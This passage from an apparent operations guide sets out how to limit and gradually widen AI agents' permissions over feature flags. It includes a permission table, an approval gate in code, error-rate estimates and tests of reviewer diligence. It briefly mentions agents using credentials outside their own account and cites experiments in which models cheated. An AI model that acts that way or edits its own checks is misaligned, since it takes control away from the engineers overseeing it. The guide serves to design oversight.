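| Flip a kill switch or safety check | No | Proposes | Off may be worse than the fault |
| Archive a record | Proposes | No | Old programs may still read the flag |
| Delete a record | No | No | Archiving is enough |
| Change flags that limit agents | No | No | The limits would stop working |

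"Proposes" means that the agent prepares the exact change and a person approves it. If the team starts ten rollouts a month with four steps each, it has 40 approvals to give, or about two per working day, which is few enough for an engineer to read each one properly. If a safety check is faulty at 3 a.m., the incident agent has to wake the on-call engineer, but this is still the right choice when the shop can't tell in advance whether the check is safer on or off.

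Permission to switch a flag off is often part of a broader permission to change it. Kaya and colleagues found a similar problem in databases, where the companies' recommended restrictions usually prevented an agent from deleting a whole table but still let it delete the rows. If the flag service can't separate the two directions, the team can put a small program between the agents and the service. The program holds the credential and applies the team's rules:

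```js
function agentMayTurnOff(flag, incident) {
  return flag.ownerAllowsAgentOff     // set by a person
    && flag.type === "release"
    && flag.rollout < 100             // old path still in use
    && flag.offTestsPassed
    && incident.flagsTurnedOff === 0; // one flag per incident
}
```

Agents must not be able to edit this program, the owner's permission, the test results or the incident record. The program should read the flag again just before changing it, because an engineer may have widened the rollout in the meantime.

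### When to change the permissions

The first restriction to loosen is probably the approval requirement for widening a rollout from 5% to 25%. The team could start by having the coding agent propose each of these steps and recording whether its proposal turned out to be right. A hundred correct proposals in a row would put the error rate below about 3%, by the same 3/*n* estimate as for orders without a failure, but collecting them would take ten months at ten proposals a month.

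FeatBit's four-week plan is too short to provide much evidence of this kind. A team that reviews 20 drafts in the third week and finds no errors can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 14%. An error rate near 14% may be acceptable for switching off new features, but it is too high for exposing customers to them. A team can gather evidence faster by giving the agent records from past rollouts, including failed ones, and asking it to decide at each step without knowing what happened next.

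The owner may approve a proposal without checking it, so approval doesn't prove that the proposal was right. The team can test for this by occasionally inserting a proposal with a deliberate mistake, such as the wrong environment, and canceling it if someone approves. If engineers approve two out of ten such proposals, the approval step is much weaker than it looks, and the team should strengthen it before giving the agent more freedom.

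The response to an agent's mistake should depend on how serious the mistake is. If one in five of the agent's switch-offs proves unnecessary, the shop has delayed a few releases and may accept that in exchange for a faster response. If the agent widens even one faulty rollout against the evidence, it should lose any permission to widen rollouts without approval. If it uses a credential from outside its own account, the team should revoke that credential the same day and find out how the agent got it, even if the change did no harm.

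When an agent switches to a new model, it should go back to only proposing changes until the new model has passed the same tests. In Vaid's experiments, models differed greatly in how often they cheated under the same instructions, so one model's good record is weak evidence that its replacement will behave well.
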